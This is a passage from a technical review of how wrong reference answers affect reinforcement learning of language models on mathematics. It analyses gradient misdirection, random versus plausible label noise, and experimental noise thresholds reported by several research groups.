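where ε is the fraction of problems with a wrong label and B is the number of problems in the batch. The typical lengths of one problem's error and one problem's clean gradient are s_e and s_g, with the error taken at right angles to the clean update. The average alignment between pairs of errors is ρ_e, and ρ_g is the same quantity for clean gradients. If ρ_e is zero, misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, whatever the noise level. If ρ_e is positive, misdirection never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), however large the batch.

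For example, suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, that errors and clean gradients have the same length, and that ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. The relative size of the misdirection is then:

| Problems per batch | Errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as clean gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
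| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

With 16 problems, it hardly matters whether the errors are aligned. With 1,024, aligned errors cause three times as much misdirection.

Random reward flips are the simplest case of errors that share no direction. If each reward flips independently with probability ε and the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the average update is exactly (1 − 2ε) times the clean one. Flipping every reward on a randomly chosen fraction ε of the problems gives the same average, because it reverses those problems' gradients. Unreachable wrong answers shrink the update less, because they only remove their problems from the sum. The average update is then (1 − ε) times the clean one, provided the corrupted problems are no different from the rest. In both cases the factor equals the average J, and the direction is unchanged.

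The effect of plausible wrong answers has no such simple formula. Each one removes the gradient that the correct answer would have given and adds a gradient towards a particular mistake, so their combined effect depends on what the mistakes have in common.

### Measuring the direction

Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each rollout's log-probability and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. An update is the sum of these gradients weighted by the rollouts' advantages, so the researchers could calculate the update for any set of rewards on the same rollouts by changing only the weights.

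Even two clean updates differ if they come from different problems. When the problems were split into two halves, the clean updates from the halves had a cosine of 0.61 on Qwen3-4B-Base, and between 0.37 and 0.84 across the five models. A noisy update can't be expected to agree with a clean one from other problems much better than that. The corrected measure is

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

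where X is the cosine between the noisy update from one half and the clean update from the other, Y compares clean with clean across the halves, and Z compares noisy with noisy. It estimates the cosine that the two kinds of update would reach in a very large batch, and a value of 1 means the same direction on average.

For majority-vote labels, c∞ was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models, and every confidence interval included 1. The alignment between errors on Qwen3-4B-Base was 0.0002 to 0.0004, no larger than for a random reward. Clean gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. Their shared component became larger than the part specific to each problem at a batch size of 37 to 66, depending on the model.

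This is less reassuring for two reasons. First, c∞ removes the deviation caused by a finite batch, but training uses finite batches. On the same problems, the majority-vote and clean updates had a cosine of 0.927 before training, an angle of about 22 degrees. Second, these comparisons leave out problems on which every rollout is wrong, where a plausible wrong label can still produce an update. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 of the clean update's length, though c∞ stayed close to 1.

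### Errors that follow a shared rule

The most informative comparison holds the error rate fixed and changes only which rewards are wrong. On the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base rollouts, Wilson and colleagues flipped rewards either at random or by their length rule, which picks the longest right and the shortest wrong solutions. The table gives c∞ for each:

| Rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
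|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 20%, random flips leave the average direction of the update intact, while the length rule turns it by more than 70 degrees. At about 30%, the update under the length rule points slightly away from the clean one. The random result at 30% is too noisy for a confidence interval, and values above 1 are estimation error.

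The errors in an ordinary answer key probably resemble the random flips more than the length rule, because a wrong entry of 10 on one problem and 64 on another may have nothing in common. But wrong entries could share a direction if, for example, an extraction program regularly stored an intermediate result, or a language model that wrote the answers misread the same kind of question every time. This is a guess, because Wilson and colleagues did not measure how well the errors in a real answer key align.

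Some evidence from complete training runs suggests that shared errors do more harm. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the initial false positive rate stayed constant.

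Before training, the wrong answer made up 12.8% of the total probability of the rewarded answers on an average problem. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. With shared parameters, rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, while not rewarding it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the difference between the two cases almost disappeared.

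The direction of the change was less robust than the ordering. With one shared wrong answer, the average ended above the starting value mainly because of one of the ten runs, and the median ended below it. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs ended above the starting value, by an average of 60 percentage points. The checker also still rewarded right answers, which a wrong entry in an answer key would not do. The experiment therefore supports the principle but does not establish a threshold for answer keys.

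Egashira and colleagues found something similar on their decimal sums. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value instead of both, the initial false positive rate fell but the trained models did worse. They attribute this to the one-sided band teaching the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Why similar updates can still end in different places

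Even if each majority-vote update is close to the clean one, the differences can build up. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 with reference answers. The gap was larger when accuracy was measured on the majority answer among 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with reference answers. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap in a test after ten steps, so misdirection within single batches is probably not the cause.

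The errors at different steps were slightly correlated. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between the errors at two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for clean updates. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than a random walk. Nine steps are too few to show whether this continues.

Errors in an answer key have more opportunity to accumulate, because the same wrong entries recur on every pass. This training used only 6,656 of 29,000 problems in its 26 steps, so it ended well before one full pass through the data. Wilson and colleagues tested stale labels by scoring the rollouts from step 20 with the untrained model's majority answers. The stale labels were right on 33% of problems, almost as often as the current majority's 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the clean update, compared with 98% for the current majority. Stale labels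 resemble a fixed answer key more closely than the current majority's answers do.

The training experiment used only one model, from the Qwen family, which can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gradient measurements cover two families, but they can't show where longer training would lead. Errors can also disrupt learning when the average direction is correct. Gupta and Joshi report a programming experiment in which flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though random flips leave the average direction unchanged.

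### The critical noise level of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues approach the same question from the corrupted problem's side. They ask when the right answer gains on the plausible wrong answer stored for the problem, and they track the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Their theorem for early training says that this quantity rises, with high probability, if the noise level ρ is below

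$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and corrupted problems. The coupling γ describes how much raising the probability of the right answer on a clean problem also raises it on a corrupted one. Formally, it is a lower bound on the average inner product of the two gradients. The critical level is the value of ρ at which the drift γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n is zero. If the advantages are equally large, a coupling of 1 gives a critical level of 50%, and a coupling of 0.25 gives 20%. According to the theorem, the wrong answer takes over above the critical level.

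The theorem assumes that γ is positive and that the right answer starts out more probable than the stored wrong one. The second assumption excludes every case where the majority vote is wrong. It may be stricter than necessary for a single update, since the right answer became more probable on most of the 76 problems where Wilson and colleagues' majority vote was wrong.

The term ρG_n is harder to accept because it has no coupling factor. It effectively assumes that the errors on all corrupted problems favour this problem's wrong answer at full strength. If errors are as unrelated as Wilson and colleagues measured, the true threshold should be higher. The paper doesn't estimate γ, so the formula can't produce a number to compare with an experiment.

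A version with a penalty for drifting from the starting model gives a lower threshold when that model gives a higher probability to the right answer. This seems doubtful, because the penalty has no effect on the first update, and if the wrong answer later becomes more likely, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the right one.

The observation behind the theorem is more convincing than the formula. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, half of them with wrong reference answers, and counted how often the majority answer was actually right. Early in training, this accuracy rose at a similar rate on clean and corrupted problems. It passed 60% on both with plausible wrong answers and 70% with unreachable ones. Later, the clean problems continued to improve while the corrupted ones fell behind. (Their method for correcting labels during training relies on the early phase.)

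The early rise on corrupted problems is very unlikely to come from their own labels, so it is good evidence that learning carries over between problems. Wilson and colleagues saw the same effect on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard MATH-500 problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times the rate expected from resampling.

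The formula also suggests why the two groups separate. As the policy learns to solve more of the clean problems in every rollout, G_c shrinks and the critical noise level falls, while corrupted problems can continue to produce updates. A noise level that was harmless at the start can therefore become harmful later, even if the data stay the same.

### A toy calculation

The example from the previous section, with J = 1 for the correct reference answer of 12 and J = −0.4 for the wrong one of 10, gives a rough idea of where the balance might lie. If every problem in the dataset looks like this one and a fraction ρ is corrupted, the average J is zero when

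$$(1-\rho)\cdot 1 - 0.4\,\rho = 0, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1.4} \approx 71\%$$

This naive sum omits most of what determines the drift. Including the standard deviation of the rewards, as *Rate or Fate?* does, lowers the break-even level to 69%. The answer-by-answer calculation, with a gain of 0.138η on a clean copy and a loss of 0.086η on a corrupted one, gives about 62%. If every wrong rollout gives the wrong reference answer (J = −1), the naive figure drops to 50%.

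The balance also shifts as the model learns, because the drift is small on problems that the policy nearly always solves. If the policy reaches 90% accuracy on the clean problems and is unchanged on the corrupted ones, the same equation gives a break-even level of about 35%.

All of these figures assume that a gain on one problem offsets an equal loss on another, but the equation describes each problem separately. Without shared parameters, the policy would learn the clean problems and unlearn the corrupted ones at any noise level, and 71% would only be the point where gains and losses average to zero. With shared parameters, the result depends on how well gains and errors carry over to other problems. If gains carry over and errors don't, the model could still improve on new problems at noise levels well above 71%, but if the errors push the parameters strongly in a common direction, they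 could prevent improvement at levels well below 71%.

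## How much corruption with random or unreachable answers learning survives

When some reference answers are unreachable, the average update shrinks but keeps its direction, so in theory a policy can learn at any noise level below 100%. Flipping the rewards on whole problems also preserves the direction, as long as fewer than 50% of problems are flipped. Experiments near both limits mostly agree, but a Llama model collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of problems, and one run with random integers as reference answers made a model much worse than it was before training.

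### Altered answers in a set of 1,209 problems

The experiment with small arithmetic changes, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1,209 problems sampled from DeepScaleR. With the original answers, GRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.9%. With 60% of the answers wrong, the model still reached 71.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it reached 67.8% and 31.2%.

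The paper repeated the test with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses this prediction where GRPO uses the group mean. The average fell from 35.4% with the original answers to 34.6% at 60% noise and 32.9% at 90%.

At 90% noise, GRPO training with about 120 correct answers and nearly 1,100 wrong ones produced roughly three quarters of the gain from clean data. But much of that gain doesn't depend on correct answers. The untrained model boxed an answer in only 60% of its MATH-500 solutions, and many ended in endless repetition. A format reward alone raised MATH-500 accuracy to 65.0% and the average to 28.7%.

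Relative to a baseline of 28.7%, correct answers add 7.2 points when the whole key is right, 5.9 points at 60% noise and 2.5 points at 90%. So 60% noise removes less than a fifth of the gain from a fully correct key, and 90% removes about two thirds.

### One correct answer against 120

The same paper found that training on a single problem can work nearly as well as training on the whole set. The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and solving it reduces to finding the cube root of 2048. Every batch contained only copies of this problem, so the model wrote 1,024 solutions to it at each step. It scored 72.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.0%, less than a point below the full set.

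That average is 3.8 points higher than the one from 120 correct answers mixed with wrong ones. If a wrong answer did nothing except remove its problem, 120 correct answers should do at least as well as one. There are a few possible reasons why they didn't:

- Some of the wrong answers were probably plausible, because changing a small number by less than ten can produce another answer that the model gives.
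- With one training problem, all 128 places in a batch hold a correct answer. At 90% noise only about 13 do.
- The researchers did not pick the sail problem at random. They ranked all 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier training run, and this one came first.

The gap was also much smaller with PPO, at 0.9 points, so it may partly be chance.

Other models benefit less from a single problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from long worked solutions, rose from an average of 37.4% to 44.3% with the sail problem and to 49.1% with the full set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.2% after training on 16 random problems, 42.5% after training on the 16 highest-ranked ones, and 42.8% after training on all 1,209. Noise in an answer key leaves a random selection of problems with correct answers, so the random 16 are the fairer comparison,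 and they still gave most of the gain from the full set.

The researchers also changed the reference answer of the sail problem. The dataset gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The model's best score on MATH-500 was 74.8% with 12.8 and 73.4% with 12.7, so a small inaccuracy made little difference. When the reference answer was a huge number that the model never produced, the best score was 64.4%.

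Training with an unreachable answer, which can never earn a reward, still gave a score of 64.4%, far above the untrained model's 36.0%, because the training objective included a small bonus for varied output. With this bonus alone, the model reached 63.4%, probably because it learned to finish its solutions properly, but accuracy soon fell to zero as the output became random. The unreachable answer therefore added almost nothing to the best score, as the advantage calculation predicts. With 4 as the reference answer, a mistake the model sometimes makes, the best score was only 57.0%, which is worse than having no usable answer.

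### The flat tail with unreachable strings

Yang and colleagues used unreachable strings as the wrong reference answers, which makes accidental matches far less likely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 competition problems from DAPO-Math. The model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. After training, it averaged 44.5% at a noise level of 10%, 38.7% at 30%, 36.1% at 50%, 36.8% at 70% and 36.2% at 90%.

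The average hardly changes between 50% and 90% noise, although the number of correct answers falls from 400 to 80. Storing an unreachable answer is much like deleting the problem, so the run at 90% noise is close to a run on 80 good problems, except that the other 720 still take up space in the batches. The experiment therefore measures how few good problems the model needs more than how well it learns despite bad ones. Results on the sail problem had already suggested that the number of good problems needed can be very small.

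Deletion doesn't explain the whole curve, though. The largest drop, 5.8 points, comes between 10% and 30% noise, where the number of correct answers falls only from 720 to 560. The two AIME sets account for about three fifths of that drop. Yang and colleagues also trained on 4,000 problems, half of them with unreachable answers, and the model averaged 40.5%. That run had 2,000 correct answers, nearly three times as many as the run at 10% noise, but scored 4.0 points lower.

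If only the number of good problems mattered, the larger run should have done at least as well. Perhaps half-empty batches slow learning more than expected. The results may also vary by several points from run to run, since Yang and colleagues give one score per setting and no spread.

Accuracy may stay flat from 50% to 90% noise because making half of the answers unreachable had already removed nearly all the benefit of a good answer key, leaving only gains that the model could have made without one. Yang and colleagues also trained the model with the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, which uses no answer key, and it averaged 36.9%. The runs at 50% to 90% noise did no better.

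On three sets of multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, mostly about science and other academic subjects, the average score fell steadily from 60.9% at 10% noise to 57.2% at 50% and 51.8% at 90%. The untrained model scored 27.7%. So training on fewer good problems lowered scores on these questions between 50% and 90% noise, even though the mathematics average stayed roughly flat over that range.

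### Flipping the reward for whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards on randomly chosen questions. They used 128 problems per step and four rollouts per problem, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The model began at 5% on MATH-500. Its best score was 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards. At lower flip rates, it learned about as fast as with correct rewards and reached similar scores. At a 50% flip rate, training collapsed. Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated a 40% flip rate, though it learned more slowly than the larger model.

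Flips at a rate of p multiply the average clean update by 1 − 2p, which reaches zero when p is 50%. Unreachable answers at a noise level of ρ multiply it by 1 − ρ, which stays positive as long as some reference answers are correct.

In the earlier example with six right rollouts out of 16, a right rollout has an advantage of +1.29 when the rewards are correct. Its average advantage falls to +0.26 when 40% of the problems have flipped rewards or when 80% have unreachable answers. A flipped problem contributes nothing useful and also cancels a clean one, so flipping the rewards on a given share of problems does as much harm on average as giving twice that share unreachable answers.

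PPO has no group mean, but the same factor applies if the critic has learned to predict the average noisy reward. Large batches then keep individual updates close to the average update. If all 128 questions count equally, a 40% flip rate leaves about 77 pushing the update in the right direction and 51 in the wrong one. The wrong ones would outnumber the right ones by chance in about one batch in a hundred, compared with nearly half of batches at a 50% flip rate.

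Lv and colleagues suggest instead that rewarding solutions with wrong answers does little harm because those solutions often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "first I need to", with a penalty for repetition. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before its reasoning grew so long that it left no space for an answer.

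This shows that the model can improve a lot without being told which answers are right. It doesn't show that rewarding wrong solutions is harmless, because the surplus of correctly rewarded questions is enough to explain learning at 40% flips. The result also makes the tolerance look less impressive, since the phrase reward accounts for about 65 of the 71 points gained in the clean run. Correct rewards add 5.6 points to the phrase reward's 70.21%, while rewards with 40% flips add only 1.8, so the flips may have removed about two thirds of the gain from checking answers. These are all peak scores, though, and 1.8 points is only nine of the 500 problems.

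Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of practical RLVR, where a fixed rule checks the answers and a faulty entry is wrong every time. The results that Lv and colleagues show strengthen this objection, because they span 150 steps and at most 19,200 questions, about a third of the dataset. Presumably no question came up twice, so the model never had the chance to learn a recurring error. However, a flipped question does more damage each time it comes up than a question with an unreachable answer, so the 40% figure is probably a cautious guide for unreachable answers.

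Lv and colleagues also argue that flipping individual rollouts hardly matters, because it only makes the correct rewards sparser. Results from programming suggest otherwise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B learned to write short Python programs from 374 problems, and the score was the average share of unit tests passed. The clean run's best score was 90.0%. With 10% of the rewards flipped, the best score was 89.1% when whole groups were flipped together and 86.4% when rollouts were flipped individually. There were only two runs with individual flips, but GLM4 9B's scores followed the same order.

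The same programming experiment gives a rough idea of tolerance at other levels. Averaged over two late checkpoints, Qwen3 8B scored within one point of the clean run at whole-group flip rates of up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean run to 1.8 above it. At 40%, the score fell substantially.

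Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to the 50% rule. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at a flip rate of 30%, even though the average update at that rate should still be 40% of the clean one. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning before training. A flip rate below 50% thus seems necessary for learning but not sufficient.

### The levels side by side

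The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in per cent unless noted otherwise. "Update left" is the factor by which the corruption multiplies the average clean update. This factor is approximate for arithmetic changes and random integers because the model sometimes gives those answers.

| Experiment | Corruption | Level | Update left | Result | Clean run | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | Small arithmetic changes | 60% | 0.4 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
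| | | 90% | 0.1 | 67.8 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Unreachable strings | 10% | 0.9 | 83.6 | – | 52.6 |
| | | 30% | 0.7 | 75.8 | – | 52.6 |
| | | 50% | 0.5 | 76.0 | – | 52.6 |
| | | 70% | 0.3 | 76.4 | – | 52.6 |
| | | 90% | 0.1 | 73.4 | – | 52.6 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Flips by question | 40% | 0.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 5 |
| | | 50% | 0 | Collapse | 75.9 | 5 |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Flips by question | 30% | 0.4 | 0 | – | – |
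| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B | Flips by group, programming | 30% | 0.4 | About 87% of tests | 89% of tests | 49% of tests |
| Zhu and Kang, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Random integers | 100% | 0 | 6.7 to 27.8 points below untrained, across benchmarks | – | – |

The size of the remaining update poorly predicts how many points a model loses. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points with a fifth of the update left, while Qwen3-4B-Base lost 7.8 points as the remaining fraction fell from 0.9 to 0.7. The amount of data may partly explain the difference. Lv and colleagues had 57,000 problems and used new ones at every step, whereas Yang and colleagues had 800, and each increase in noise left fewer with correct answers.

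### Random integers in place of every answer

Zhu and Kang replaced every reference answer with a random integer from 1 to 1000 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points from its level before training, depending on the benchmark. This may understate the damage, because they trained for two passes through the data instead of their usual three. They stopped early because pilot runs had collapsed by the end of the second pass.

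A random integer used as the reference answer should leave the policy unchanged if the policy never produces it. The training set-up had no penalty for drift that could move the model, and its weight decay would shrink the parameters by only about 0.002% over 400 steps. The collapse must therefore come almost entirely from rollouts that matched a random integer.

Each step had 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts. If they all ended in whole numbers from 1 to 1000, about one per step would match its problem's random reference answer by luck. Rollouts for the same problem tend to agree, so some steps would have several matches and many would have none. Few of the matches would be correct answers. At most about 13 of the roughly 12,800 problems would be given their correct answer by chance.

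In ordinary training, one lucky match would have little effect among dozens of informative problems, but here it alone would determine the update. A lone match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and optimizers such as Adam rescale small or infrequent gradients, so these rare updates can still move the parameters considerably. The learning rate was also five times the one Lv and colleagues used. The rewards would not favour correct solutions, so they would not counteract the drift.

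The matches may also push the model towards whole-number answers. A solution that ends in a whole number from 1 to 1000 has a small chance of a reward whether it is right or wrong, while one that ends in a fraction or an algebraic expression has none. The easiest way to earn more reward is to give a whole number every time, which would lower accuracy on any benchmark with other kinds of answers. This is speculation, but it fits random answers better than the explanation Zhu and Kang give for their runs with model-generated wrong answers. In their account, training entrenches mistakes the model already favours, and a random integer is rarely one of those mistakes.

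If lucky matches are the cause, the result is weak evidence about lower noise levels. With 90% random integers, six or seven of the 64 problems in each step would still have correct answers, and their updates should usually outweigh one lucky match. At 99%, fewer than one problem per step would have a correct answer, so correct answers and lucky matches would be about equally common. The highest share of random integers that learning survives would then lie somewhere above 90%, close to the theoretical limit for unreachable answers.

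## How much corruption with plausible wrong answers learning survives

At the same noise level, plausible wrong answers should do more damage than random or unreachable ones, because they reward the policy for repeating its own mistakes. Three groups have measured how much more, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise, Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models tolerate 70% noise on some subjects, and Yang and colleagues found that training with 90% noise left a model worse than it was before.

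All three groups used the model's own mistakes as reference answers, so differences in the type of noise don't explain why their results conflict. Gupta and Joshi use such differences to reconcile most conflicts of this kind, for example when one experiment used random flips and another used the model's own errors.

### A loss that starts at 10%

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 DeepScaleR problems that the model had got wrong, using its wrong answers as the reference answers. They had first removed any of these answers that turned out to be right. Training ran for three passes through the data, about 600 steps. They tested the model on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and AMC 2023 and 2024.

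Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean training at 10% noise and 9.8 points lower at 100%. It fell consistently between those levels, and the loss was already measurable at 20 to 30% noise. At 100%, accuracy was down 8.6 points on MATH-500, 8.9 on AMC and 11.4 on AIME.

The loss at 10% noise is too small to mean much by itself. If the five benchmarks count equally, two or three AIME problems are enough to produce it. Elsewhere in their results, Zhu and Kang report slightly different losses for 100% noise (9.0 points on MATH-500 and 10.0 on AIME), so a difference of about a point is within measurement error. The trend is more convincing, because accuracy on all three competitions declined as noise increased.

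These losses are large compared with the gain from training on correct answers. On MATH-500, the model trained only on wrong answers scored about the same as the untrained model on a single attempt, so its nine-point loss was nearly the whole gain. At 50% noise, the loss was a little over three points, or roughly a third of the gain.

The size of the loss also depends on when training stops. Average accuracy kept rising until about step 600 when training used correct answers, but with only wrong answers it peaked near step 200 and then declined. At 50% noise, accuracy on AIME began to fall after about 400 steps while the clean run kept improving. The gap would have been smaller at step 200.

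### Seven pairs of model and subject

To corrupt a problem, Rahman and colleagues drew 96 solutions from the untrained model and replaced the reference answer with the most frequent final answer that their checker rejected. They kept only problems that the untrained model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so every corrupted problem had at least one wrong answer that the policy could produce. The training set had 2,048 problems, and each run lasted 496 steps.

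Their seven pairs of model and subject cover mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and what they call graph tasks, which are two kinds of computer-generated puzzle, one of which is to find the largest island on a grid. Most models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but the graph tasks needed larger ones because the small models never solved them in 16 attempts.

Up to 30% noise, most pairs stayed close to their results with the original answers. Beyond that they separated:

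- Qwen models on mathematics and science kept their gains up to 70% noise, and some improvement on new problems survived even when almost every answer was wrong.
- Llama on mathematics and on science deteriorated from 50%.
- Qwen on graph tasks also deteriorated from 50%.

For Llama and for the graph tasks, the noise level went no higher than 90%, because the untrained model could not produce valid solutions to some problems even in 96 attempts. Rahman and colleagues present all their results as training curves, on which a gap of two or three points is easy to overlook, so "close to clean" is less precise than the numerical losses Zhu and Kang report.

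Llama's results deteriorated at 50% noise, even though it still had 1,024 problems with correct answers. In separate runs on small clean sets, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new ones. A shortage of correct answers therefore doesn't explain the deterioration, and the wrong answers must have done some of the damage.

Qwen has a much larger surplus of correct answers. Eight clean problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 29.7 points on MATH-500, slightly more than the full set had achieved by the same step, and the full set still contains about 614 correct answers at 70% noise. The graph tasks are harder to interpret because the largest set available for Qwen had only 882 problems. If the noise runs used that set, 50% noise left about 440 correct answers, and a shortage of correct answers may have contributed to the results.

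### Wrong answers renewed during training

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with eight rollouts each, as in their runs with unreachable strings. This time, the wrong reference answers were mistakes the current policy had just made.

The average on the six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 38.2% at 10% noise, 37.0% at 30%, 35.5% at 50% and 35.0% at 70%. At 90% it was 21.7%, below the starting point. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 74.2% at 70% noise to 43.0% at 90%, compared with 52.6% before training. The average on the three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell with each increase in noise, from 56.8% at 10% to 46.7% at 70%, and at 90% it was 25.8%, also below the untrained model.

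Having only 80 correct answers left explains little of the collapse. With unreachable strings at 90% noise, training on the same number of correct answers gave an average of 36.2%, which is 14.5 points higher. Almost all of that difference must come from rewarding mistakes, unless one of the two runs was very unlucky.

The earlier break-even calculation gives a rough idea of why the collapse comes so late. If m is the share of wrong rollouts that match the stored wrong answer, the average J at a noise level ρ is

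$$\bar J = (1-\rho) - \rho\, m$$

At 70% noise, the average J is positive when m is below 43%, which is plausible for a model whose mistakes are varied. At 90% noise, it is negative once m exceeds 11%. If the inserted answer comes from the same eight rollouts the policy learns from, at least one of them matches it, so m can't be less than 12.5% and the average J at 90% noise must be negative. This calculation is as rough as before, but it puts the turning point in the right interval.

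Gupta and Joshi class wrong answers taken from the model's own errors as ones a policy can't exploit, and expect them to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The results of Zhu and Kang fit that expectation, as do those of Yang and colleagues up to 70% corruption, but the 13-point drop that Yang and colleagues found between 70% and 90% does not.

At 10% noise, the model averaged 44.5% when the wrong answers were unreachable strings. Making them plausible, on just 80 of the 800 problems, lowered the average by 6.3 points, about twice as much as then raising the noise from 10% to 70% did. This gap is surprisingly large, because at 30%, 50% and 70% noise the two kinds of wrong answer differed by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. The two AIME sets account for about half of the gap, and each setting has only one score, so the run with unreachable strings may have gone unusually well. But the model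 also lost 5.8 points on MATH-500, a difference of 29 problems, so it would be rash to attribute the whole gap to luck.

Yang and colleagues varied the amount of data and the model only at 50% noise. More data helped even though half of it was misleading. With 4,000 problems instead of 800, the mathematics average rose from 35.5% to 37.8% and the multiple-choice average from 49.1% to 55.3%.

Two larger models show a clearer difference between the kinds of noise. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 29.5% to 40.5% with plausible wrong answers and to 46.8% with unreachable ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had already learned from long worked solutions, rose from 34.8% to 38.1% with plausible wrong answers and to 44.2% with unreachable ones. Its MATH-500 score was 72.2% both before and after training with plausible wrong answers.

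Plausible wrong answers lowered both larger models' scores by about six points more than unreachable ones did, compared with 0.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The small difference is probably the exception, because at 50% noise unreachable answers had already reduced the smaller model's score to about the level it reached with majority voting and no answer key, which left little room for a further drop.

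### What each threshold refers to

| Experiment | Noise level | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% | 1.5 points lower | Clean training |
| | 100% | 9.8 points lower | Clean training |
| Rahman and colleagues, most pairs | Up to 30% | Close | Clean training |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen on mathematics and science | Up to 70% | Gains persist | Untrained model |
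| Rahman and colleagues, Llama on mathematics and science, Qwen on graph tasks | From 50% | Deterioration | Lower noise levels |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 70% | 10.2 points higher | Untrained model |
| | 90% | 3.1 points lower | Untrained model |

Much of the conflict comes from the last column. "No safe threshold" means that any noise makes the result worse than clean training would, while "tolerates 70%" means that training at that level is still worth doing. Yang and colleagues' run at 70% noise fits both descriptions. It ended 10.2 points above the untrained model but 9.5 points below their run with 10% unreachable strings, the closest to a clean run in their results.

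The two standards differ most when clean training improves the model a lot. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500. If noise took away nine of them, as 100% noise did in Zhu and Kang's experiments, the remaining 21 would still look like a robust improvement. Part of that 30-point gain comes from testing on sampled solutions, because an untrained model makes more careless errors when sampling than when it always takes the most probable next token.

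The two studies also used different problems. Rahman and colleagues drew evenly from the range of difficulty that their filter allowed. The untrained model solved more than half of these problems at least eight times in 16, so on those problems no wrong answer could be more common than the right one. Zhu and Kang started from problems that their model had got wrong, so the wrong reference answer was often the policy's most common answer. The rewards during training are consistent with this difference. Zhu and Kang's model earned about two and a half times as much reward from wrong answers as from correct ones, whereas in the experiments of Rahman and colleagues more noise generally meant less reward.

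This matters because progress on clean problems also helps with corrupted ones. If the policy already gives the right answer more often than the stored mistake, that help can make the mistake so rare that it seldom earns a reward. If the mistake is more common, the policy is rewarded for it from the first step. The mistake was probably more common on many of the problems Zhu and Kang used, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues would not cover those problems.

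The filter weakens the effect of each wrong answer, but it also makes losing each correct answer more harmful, because it leaves out the problems whose correct answers would have taught the model nothing. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

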